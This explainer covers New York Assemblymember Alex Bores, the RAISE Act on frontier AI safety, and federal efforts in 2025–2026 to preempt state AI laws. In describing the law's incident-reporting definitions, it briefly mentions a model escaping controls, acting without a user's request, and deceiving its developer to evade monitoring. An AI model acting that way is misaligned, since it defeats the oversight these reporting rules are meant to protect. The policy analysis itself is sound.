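# Alex Bores's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

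## Alex Bores, the RAISE Act and federal preemption

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Since May 2025 he has opposed federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI, first a moratorium proposed in Congress and then an executive order from President Donald Trump. The dispute concerns federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Bores also wants one national framework for most AI questions, and campaigned on one when he ran for Congress in 2026.

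Bores, born in 1990, has represented part of Manhattan's East Side since January 2023. He holds a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech, where he specialized in machine learning. He worked for several years at Palantir, the data analytics company co-founded by Peter Thiel, and quit over its work with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025). He then worked at startups, one of which used AI models to help banks catch money laundering. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, he described himself as the first Democrat in office at any level in New York with a computer science degree. He wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored it in the Senate.

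### How preemption works

Article VI of the Constitution contains the Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land." The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, had no such rule, and state courts sometimes declined to apply federal law, the law professor Elizabeth Joh explains in the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Constitution Breakdown #9*. The clause ended that uncertainty and lets Congress pass laws that override state law. Congress does not have to use this power, and federal and state rules operate side by side on many subjects.

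Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when Congress has left the matter open and a court infers that state law must give way. Joh gives several grounds for that inference. In some fields, such as foreign policy, the federal interest is so strong that states may not regulate at all. In other fields, courts ask whether a person can obey both laws at once and whether the state law obstructs the federal one. If the two laws can operate together, both may stand. Courts decide these questions case by case, and Congress has not passed a general statute on advanced AI that state laws could conflict with.

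A federal statute can also set a floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which is a standard they may not exceed. Suppose Congress required AI companies to report serious accidents within fifteen days. Under a floor, New York could keep requiring a report within three days. Under a ceiling, the New York rule would be preempted, even though a company that reported within three days would satisfy both governments. Much of the argument over AI preemption is about whether Congress would enact a floor or a ceiling.

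A president cannot preempt state AI laws by executive order alone, because the Supremacy Clause gives precedence to federal law and an executive order is not a statute. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only under authority from Congress. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, discuss Trump's order of December 2025, which directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI. The commission had never regulated AI developers in this way, and Phillips-Robins and Singer think it probably lacks the legal authority to override state AI laws. They consider an act of Congress the most likely way for the RAISE Act to be lost.

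### The bill that the legislature passed

Bores wrote a first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024 and sent it to all the major AI developers, who returned proposed edits. He circulated a second draft that December, published the bill in March 2025, and amended it in May and again in June. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he traced the bill to the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. He said the companies were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety documents. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he attributed this to competition, saying that a company comes under pressure to skip safety steps when its rivals skip them and reach the market first.

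Both houses passed the bill in June 2025. Its text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. A frontier model was generally one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill also covered cheaper models that a developer had made by distillation (using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one) if the computing cost more than $5 million.

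The duties centred on what the bill called critical harm, which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and give the state attorney general fuller access on request. It also had to keep records of its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm."

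After deploying a model, a developer had to disclose any safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. Safety incidents included the theft or escape of model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves), the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event could qualify even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

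The most contested provision, a single sentence, forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." The attorney general could seek a court order as well as a fine. Bores described the bill to Tech Brew as light-touch regulation under which a company designs its own safety plan and sticks to it, but that description omits this provision. A company could have followed its plan and still have broken the law if a court found the remaining risk unreasonable. Much would have depended on how the attorney general interpreted "unreasonable," as Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer.

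### The law that Hochul signed

The bill then went six months without a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul. Trade groups asked her to veto it, including the Chamber of Progress, which wrote that it lacked "a clear policy rationale." The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, by Transformer's count.

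Meanwhile, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law requires developers of frontier models to publish information about them and to report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, though they choose their own methods. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers inside AI companies, but it has no equivalent to New York's release bar.

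New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. In December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The two sides were at first deadlocked. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders then won back some stricter terms. Hochul signed the bill on December 19.

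Her motive is uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that she gave no public explanation for the shift, and suggested that the California model seemed less likely to provoke the industry. But in a memorandum attached to her signature, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection is a reason for clearer drafting, but does not by itself explain why the fines were cut to a tenth of their original amount.

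The chapter amendment passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, by the chronology in an article by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. It repealed the article of law that the June bill had created and put a new one in its place. The main changes are these:

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
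| Harm in view | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden where the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 where there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
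| Reports go to | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The revenue test changes who is covered. Some AI developers raise very large sums from investors while selling little or nothing, and the June bill would have covered them because of their spending. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company. Under the amended law, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report on it and disclose critical incidents. But the clause on fines in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot use it to fine a smaller company that fails to do so.

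The 72-hour deadline survived, which the sponsors counted among their gains, but the amendments considerably narrowed what companies must report. Under the new definition, the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only trigger that does not require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Under the June bill, a company that lost the weights of its best model to a foreign intelligence service would clearly have had to tell New York if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but under the amended law it may not have to until the theft leads to death or injury.

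The amended law no longer contains the release bar. The nearest provision requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, but leaves that decision to the developer. The law does constrain releases indirectly, because companies must comply with their own frameworks. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain level of danger and then does so, the attorney general can seek a fine. A company can reduce that risk by promising less in its framework. The amended law also forbids large developers to operate in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs, but this registration rule applies regardless of how dangerous a model is.

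Some of the provisions the sponsors won back could matter more over time. The new office may write regulations and add reporting or publication requirements, and it must publish an annual report from 2028. Large developers must send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The office may also designate a federal rule on incident reporting as a substitute for the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Companies that choose to follow the federal rule must send New York copies of their reports. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe this provision as covering the state's transparency standard in general, but the statutory text covers only incident reports.

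### How Bores describes the result

Bores treated the signing as a victory, telling Route Fifty that the sponsors had shown that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step. By May 2026 he was more critical, saying in New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), an interview with local journalists, that Hochul's edits had significantly watered down the bill. He said the final law was weaker than the one the legislature passed and "weaker still than versions that I proposed earlier." He still called it the strongest AI safety law in the country, and said he was "embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country."

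Bores's claim is fair on most points when measured against SB 53, the comparison he drew. New York requires faster reports and more detailed safety plans, and it has a dedicated office with power to make rules. It also requires a report once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires one only after the incident is established. The exception is whistleblowers, for whom the RAISE Act adds no protection, though Phillips-Robins and Singer note that existing New York law may already cover them. They call the differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful," which seems about right.

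Another of Bores's claims, that the RAISE Act was first in the nation, is weaker. On December 8, 2025, while the bill was still on Hochul's desk, he and Gounardes attacked Trump's coming executive order in a joint statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), and referred to "our first-in-the-nation RAISE Act." California had enacted SB 53 ten weeks earlier. Bores and Gounardes had welcomed that law the day it was enacted in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), where they compared the RAISE Act to "California's new law" and said that both make developers plan for safety.

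The phrase is easier to defend if one distinguishes transparency standards from safety standards. A transparency standard makes a company disclose its plans, tests and failures but lets it decide what to release, while a safety standard sets a minimum that the company must meet whatever it discloses. Bores mentions both in his op-ed, crediting "minimum standards and transparency requirements" with solving the same problem in New York's cybersecurity rules. He told Transformer that where a market may fail, government's role is "to set a basic floor of safety." SB 53 is a transparency standard. The June bill was both, because of its release bar. If Hochul had signed it unchanged, New York could have claimed a kind of rule that SB 53 lacks. The joint statement did not include that argument, and eleven days later she signed on terms that removed the bar. The law that takes effect in January 2027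 is mostly a transparency standard and leaves each company to write its own safety minimum.

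## The 2025 moratorium and executive order, and Bores's response

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, first through the budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. After both attempts failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The budget measure offered no national standard to replace the state rules, and the order explicitly covered the period before one existed.

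### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) explains that a moratorium, unlike ordinary preemption, suspends the states' authority for a fixed period and need not replace their rules with federal ones. The center, a liberal think tank, opposed the measure.

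The House text covered state and local laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI, including laws already in force. States could still have enforced their criminal laws and laws that "facilitate" AI. In Alvarez's view, the definitions were so broad that they could have applied to almost any computational tool, and both private parties and the federal government could have sued to enforce the ban.

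The ban would have covered the RAISE Act. The act regulates AI models and relies on civil fines, so the exemption for criminal law would not have applied. If the ten years had run from July 4, 2025, the day Trump signed the budget bill, New York could not have enforced the act until July 2035.

Gounardes and Bores (2025) responded on May 12, the week a House committee advanced the measure, with a joint statement titled *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*. They argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to declare it safe and then leave it "unmonitored for a decade," and that the ban risked creating "a 10-year regulatory vacuum" in which states could not protect residents from new dangers. They offered the RAISE Act as an example of regulation compatible with a thriving industry and called the federal proposal "abdication."

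The moratorium would have left Congress free to regulate AI itself, so this argument depends on the prediction that Congress would do nothing for ten years. Bores and Gounardes did not defend that prediction in the statement, but Alvarez gives two reasons to take it seriously. Congress had debated privacy for years without passing a comprehensive law. It also tends to act when conflicting rules become a problem, as in the 1990s, when contradictory court rulings on the liability of online platforms helped produce Section 230, the federal law that settled the matter. By blocking state laws, a moratorium would have removed some of the pressure on Congress to act. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's unsigned explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*. That fits the prediction but covers only the first sixteen months of the ten years.

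The point about the speed of change is easier to defend. As Alvarez notes, large language models did not exist ten years earlier, so a legislator writing a ten-year ban in 2015 could not have known which state powers to preserve.

The ban also covered much more than the RAISE Act. Bores and Gounardes warned of AI systems that discriminate and manipulate, harms that their own bill did not address. Alvarez lists other laws at risk, including limits in Minnesota and Texas on political deepfakes before elections.

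### The Senate version and the 99–1 vote

Republicans were passing the budget bill by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions that mainly concern matters other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.5 billion federal fund for extending internet access. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to remain eligible for additional BEAD money.

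Alvarez disputes that the choice was so simple. She writes that Cruz's first text mentioned BEAD only in passing and would have bound every state, whether or not it took the money. The revised text linked the ban more closely to $500 million in new funding, but she thought it probably put the whole $42.5 billion at risk. If the ban was a genuine funding condition, New York could have kept the RAISE Act enforceable by giving up some money. On Alvarez's reading, the first text gave the state no such option, and the revised text made it far more expensive.

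Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the Senate language would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. Her concerns did not include catastrophic risks from frontier models, so the exemptions probably would not have covered the RAISE Act. A five-year ban would have kept New York from enforcing the act until about July 2030, three and a half years after it is now due to take effect.

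During the final session of votes on the bill, Blackburn turned against the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

The 99-1 vote overstates how united senators were against preemption. Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, urged the chamber to remove the provision once the deal had failed, according to a Politico report quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Tillis cast the only vote against removal, so Cruz was among the 99. Blackburn said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act," which leaves room for preemption later. Cantwell welcomed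 the chance to work on "a new federal framework," in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Alvarez, who wanted the measure defeated, attributes its failure to poor drafting and the contortions that reconciliation required, not to near-unanimous opposition among senators to a ban on state AI laws.

The vote is still good evidence that this particular bargain was unacceptable. States would have lost their powers without gaining federal protections, and shortening the ban to five years did not win it enough support. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the proposal. With its defeat, supporters also lost their easiest route through the Senate. The budget bill passed 51–50 on Vice President J.D. Vance's tie-breaking vote, whereas an ordinary bill would probably need 60 votes.

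These accounts of the vote do not mention Bores. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that more than 260 state legislators called the moratorium "reckless" in a letter, but does not name the signers, so it is unclear from the article whether Bores was one of them. The May statement puts his opposition on record, but it does not show that he influenced the Senate.

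### The defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again that November. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on November 17 that they were seeking support for including a ban on enforcing state AI laws in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it because Congress treats it as must-pass. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, asking for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" in the defense bill or a separate one.

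The leaders had not released the text when Quinlan wrote on November 19, so its exact effect on the RAISE Act is unknown. By then the act had passed both houses in Albany and was awaiting Hochul's decision. A ban on enforcement like the one in the budget bill would have prevented the state from enforcing the act even if she signed it.

The plan met immediate resistance. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it a "poison pill." Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, noted that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson had not yet done much to promote it. According to Addicting Info, all efforts to revive the moratorium in later must-pass bills have failed.

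A few weeks later, Bores gave his view of bans like this in an NPR interview, available as UPR's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws*. He said that Congress should pass a national standard, but that if it fails to agree on one, it should not "stop anyone else from taking action to protect their citizens." He was repeating the vacuum argument, but this time he openly stated his prediction about Congress.

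### The executive order of December 2025

While the defense bill was under discussion, the White House was drafting an executive order. Trump signed it on December 11 as Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to strengthen American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework." Until that framework exists, the administration is to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. The order criticizes a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination but does not name the RAISE Act.

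The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, including those it thought the task force should consider. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The second criterion is the more likely threat to the RAISE Act, because most of the act's duties involve publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. But a state can require many kinds of disclosure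 without violating the First Amendment, so listing the act would not have established that it was invalid.

Two provisions used federal money as leverage. States with listed laws were to lose access, as far as federal law allowed, to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the part of the program's money not spent on building networks. Federal agencies were also to consider placing conditions on their discretionary grants, which might require a state with a conflicting AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Under such an agreement, the RAISE Act would have remained law, but New York could not have enforced it.

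The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt the legal basis for this step. The FCC's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list, so a delay in the list would also postpone the FCC's work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws requiring changes to truthful AI outputs. That provision has little bearing on the RAISE Act, which does not regulate the content of AI outputs.

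Finally, Trump directed two White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. The proposal could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state government's own use of AI. The order did not name safety rules for frontier models as an exception, though it allowed for other exceptions.

All of these provisions are instructions to federal officials. None voids a state law, which an executive order cannot do without a statute behind it. The task force would have to persuade a judge to block a state law. The funding provisions could cost New York federal money if it keeps its law, but the state could accept the loss and go on enforcing the law. Trump acknowledged that full preemption requires Congress when he asked for legislation.

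### What Bores said about the order

Bores and Gounardes attacked the order before they had seen the final version. On December 8, after Trump had said he would sign it that week, they issued a statement titled *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025). They said that Trump was giving technology billionaires the ability to make huge profits "with zero consideration for the risks to our kids, our safety, and our future," and that states like New York "must fight back."

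The December statement is angrier than the May one and contains less argument. It does not mention the regulatory vacuum again or call for a national standard. It also calls the coming order a ban on state regulation, which overstates what Trump signed three days later. A state legislator had reason to fear a ban after the two attempts in Congress, but the order left every state law in force.

After the signing, Bores told NPR that the order "just encourages the attorney general to sue," and that "nothing was stopping the attorney general from doing that before." He added that companies and private citizens could also have sued but none had, which suggested to him that nobody had considered the laws onerous. He concluded that Trump was sending a political message.

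He was right that the order created no new legal grounds for a lawsuit. The lack of earlier suits is weaker evidence, because companies had little reason to sue over duties that did not yet bind them. Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 would not take effect until January, and Colorado had postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination. Bores also left out the funding conditions, which could pressure a state without the administration first winning a case.

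### What the order had produced by December 2026

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, so the order did not deter New York from legislating. The attorney general established the task force by memorandum on January 9, 2026. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), as the memorandum is titled, largely repeats the order's wording.

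The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11. S&P Global Market Intelligence described it in advance as a road map for the task force. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the year's federal preemption efforts published on November 29, does not mention the list. If the department has not published it, the FCC's 90-day period has not begun.

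The first court action came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. This was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

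No court ruled on that claim before the law changed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that the company, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the judge to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law. The judge agreed. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, centred on telling people when an automated system influences an important decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The replacement takes effect in January 2027, but enforcement was still suspended in October, Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

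The administration could reasonably count this as a success, but how much it contributed is hard to measure. Before the suit, industry had heavily criticized the 2024 law and Colorado had delayed it.

In August the Justice Department filed a statement in a second xAI case, a challenge to a Minnesota law banning AI tools that "nudify" images of people. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the department took no side on xAI's request for an injunction, but it argued that the state law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The White House had earlier said that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. The judge denied the injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was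 constitutional, according to the summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed.

The White House released its recommendations for legislation on March 20. In July, more than three months after its deadline, the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The draft treats a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

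An Associated Press report of June 14, 2026, carried by ABC News as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found no indication that the administration had carried out its threat to withhold money from states or had sued over a state's AI law. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, although there the department had joined a company's lawsuit instead of starting its own. By then, state legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Illinois legislators had passed a frontier safety bill that built on the California and New York laws and added independent audits.

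As of early December 2026, the federal government appears to have neither listed nor challenged the RAISE Act. The Colorado case offers little guidance on how a challenge would go, since the RAISE Act does not regulate discrimination. The department would probably have to argue that the act's reporting duties compel speech or burden interstate commerce, and either argument would also threaten California's similar law. New York is preparing to enforce the act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, and the state has opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

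## Bores's argument for state action and the replies to it

Bores warned that stopping the states from acting would leave a regulatory vacuum. In interviews between May and December 2025, he also argued that states regulate AI well. He said that states act and correct themselves faster than Congress, and that the best of their rules become national. In his view, the feared patchwork of state laws did not yet exist, and the RAISE Act mostly held a few companies to promises they had already made.

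### Speed and self-correction

Bores told Tech Brew in November 2025 that lobbyists in Washington worry about state laws because they think states are as static as the federal government. By his count, Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774. He said New York also regularly lets laws expire, renews them and changes them. He would call it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

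He gave no source for either number, but a small miscount would not matter. Even if Congress had passed twice as many laws, New York would still have passed fourteen for each federal one. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, give a more relevant comparison. In 2024 the states enacted 238 laws on technology policy and the federal government enacted one. The average state therefore enacted fewer than five, compared with one federal law, a much narrower gap than the one Bores described.

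Neither comparison measures what his argument depends on. A count of laws treats a bill that renames a bridge the same as a state budget, and Congress often puts many measures into one statute. The AI moratorium was itself one provision of a budget bill.

A better test is how long a legislature takes to write a rule and then fix it. The RAISE Act will have taken about 29 months to go from Bores's first draft to taking effect. That is slow compared with AI development, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in that time. In *The RAISE Act*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from about May 2025, Bores said chapter amendments would let New York update the bill between June and December if the technology changed. The state later rewrote the bill, but mainly to bring it closer to California's law.

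Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, which shows that a state can undo a mistake. But companies had by then spent two years facing a law that never applied to them. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) opposes broad preemption but accepts that regulating a new technology too early can lock in bad rules. New York has modest protection against this. From 2028, the new state office must include any recommended changes to the act in its annual report, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

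Speed also matters less if officials know too little. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified national security information that federal officials have. Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants Congress to preempt state regulation of frontier models. His objection is strongest against laws that require a state to judge how dangerous a model is, as the release ban in the June bill might have done. The final RAISE Act leaves testing and risk thresholds to the companies. It also lets the state office pass incident reports to other government bodies, which may know more.

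### States as laboratories

Bores also relies on the old idea that states are "laboratories of democracy." He told Tech Brew that states try out different policies, and "eventually the bad policies fade away, and the best ones might become federal."

Thierer replies that this does not work when one or two large states in effect set the rule for everyone. A company that sells one AI model nationwide will probably build its compliance around the strictest large state. A state that prefers lighter rules then cannot test them, because companies are already following the stricter ones. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, adds that people outside California have to live with its AI rules but cannot vote there. He makes this objection in *Who Regulates AI?*, a discussion published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, he argues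 that the size of a state's economy should not give it more authority over other Americans.

The history of other technologies partly supports Bores. Bullock shows that the federal government and the states have always divided authority over important new technologies gradually, as problems became clear. Cities were the main regulators of electric power at first, and states began to take over in 1907. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave a federal agency control of interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Thierer's side can also use this example, because Congress acted after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Bullock thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development.

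*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) goes further in defending the states and counts their role as testing grounds among federalism's lasting advantages. But frontier AI laws have produced few results so far. New York's first public report on incidents is not due until 2028, and Illinois's is due by January 2029. Until then, states can learn little from one another's experience, although they can copy the wording of one another's laws.

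States have copied a good deal from each other. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he had once copied a California law on tech workers' inventions exactly, and that the industry supported his bill because it created no extra work. Copying makes compliance easier but leaves fewer differences to compare. Illinois's audit requirement is closer to a real experiment. The version of the RAISE Act that Bores discussed in that interview included audits. New York's final law does not require them, but Illinois adopted the requirement in 2026. If the audits prove useful, Congress will have a working example to draw on.

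### The interstate commerce objection

Opponents also argue that state laws on frontier models may be unconstitutional even if Congress never preempts them. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too heavily, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this rule, a court strikes down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, or if it regulates conduct that takes place wholly outside the state.

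Perault and Ramaswamy apply both tests to the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, an interested party that invests in AI startups, supported the moratorium and backed a group that lobbied against the bill. They point out that the bill covered any model deployed in New York. A developer that worked entirely in another state and had no New York customers could have been liable because someone else had built a New York service on its model. The bill would also have required a company in Seattle or Austin to publish information about safety work done entirely there.

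The Supreme Court made such arguments harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The law banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, including pigs raised in other states. According to a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, the Biden administration's Justice Department had warned that such rules would force the industry to conform to whichever large state was the "greatest outlier," which is very close to Thierer's complaint about AI.

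The ruling was splintered, and part of the objection still applies. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer, says that a state law is not invalid merely because it has practical effects elsewhere, but he thinks one that directly regulates out-of-state conduct would still raise serious questions. William Jay, another appellate lawyer, singles out rules that bar a company from marketing a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork with one state. The final RAISE Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, but only if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in New York. SB 53 may be more open to challenge because, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, it does not expressly limit its geographic reach.

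The claim that the RAISE Act would crush startups is weak. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for large ones. But the June bill's spending test would have exempted nearly all startups, and the final law's revenue test exempts most of them from its heaviest duties. In a later article, *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) say judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. A court must find the burden clearly excessive before it strikes down a law, so the lack of data would probably help New York.

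### The patchwork

Bores agreed in the December 2025 interview carried by UPR that fifty state standards and no federal one could in theory hamper development, "but that's not what we have." He counted one existing transparency standard, in California, and one pending safety standard, in New York. Seven months earlier, he had told The Cognitive Revolution that about six states were working on frontier model laws and that their legislators shared a group text. "Having 1 standard is way better," he said, but some state had to go first.

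His count was right for laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but it leaves out almost all other AI laws. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* reports that legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI-related laws in 2025 and passed more than 180. Thierer points to conflicting definitions of basic terms, including "artificial intelligence," and quotes three Democratic governors who shared his concern. One was Hochul, who said in September 2025 that differing state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation." Her concern may help explain why she later asked for California's text.

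But the burden is smaller than the number of laws would suggest. Frazier, who favors national rules, says most of the bills are narrow and deal with local matters. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden AI companies.

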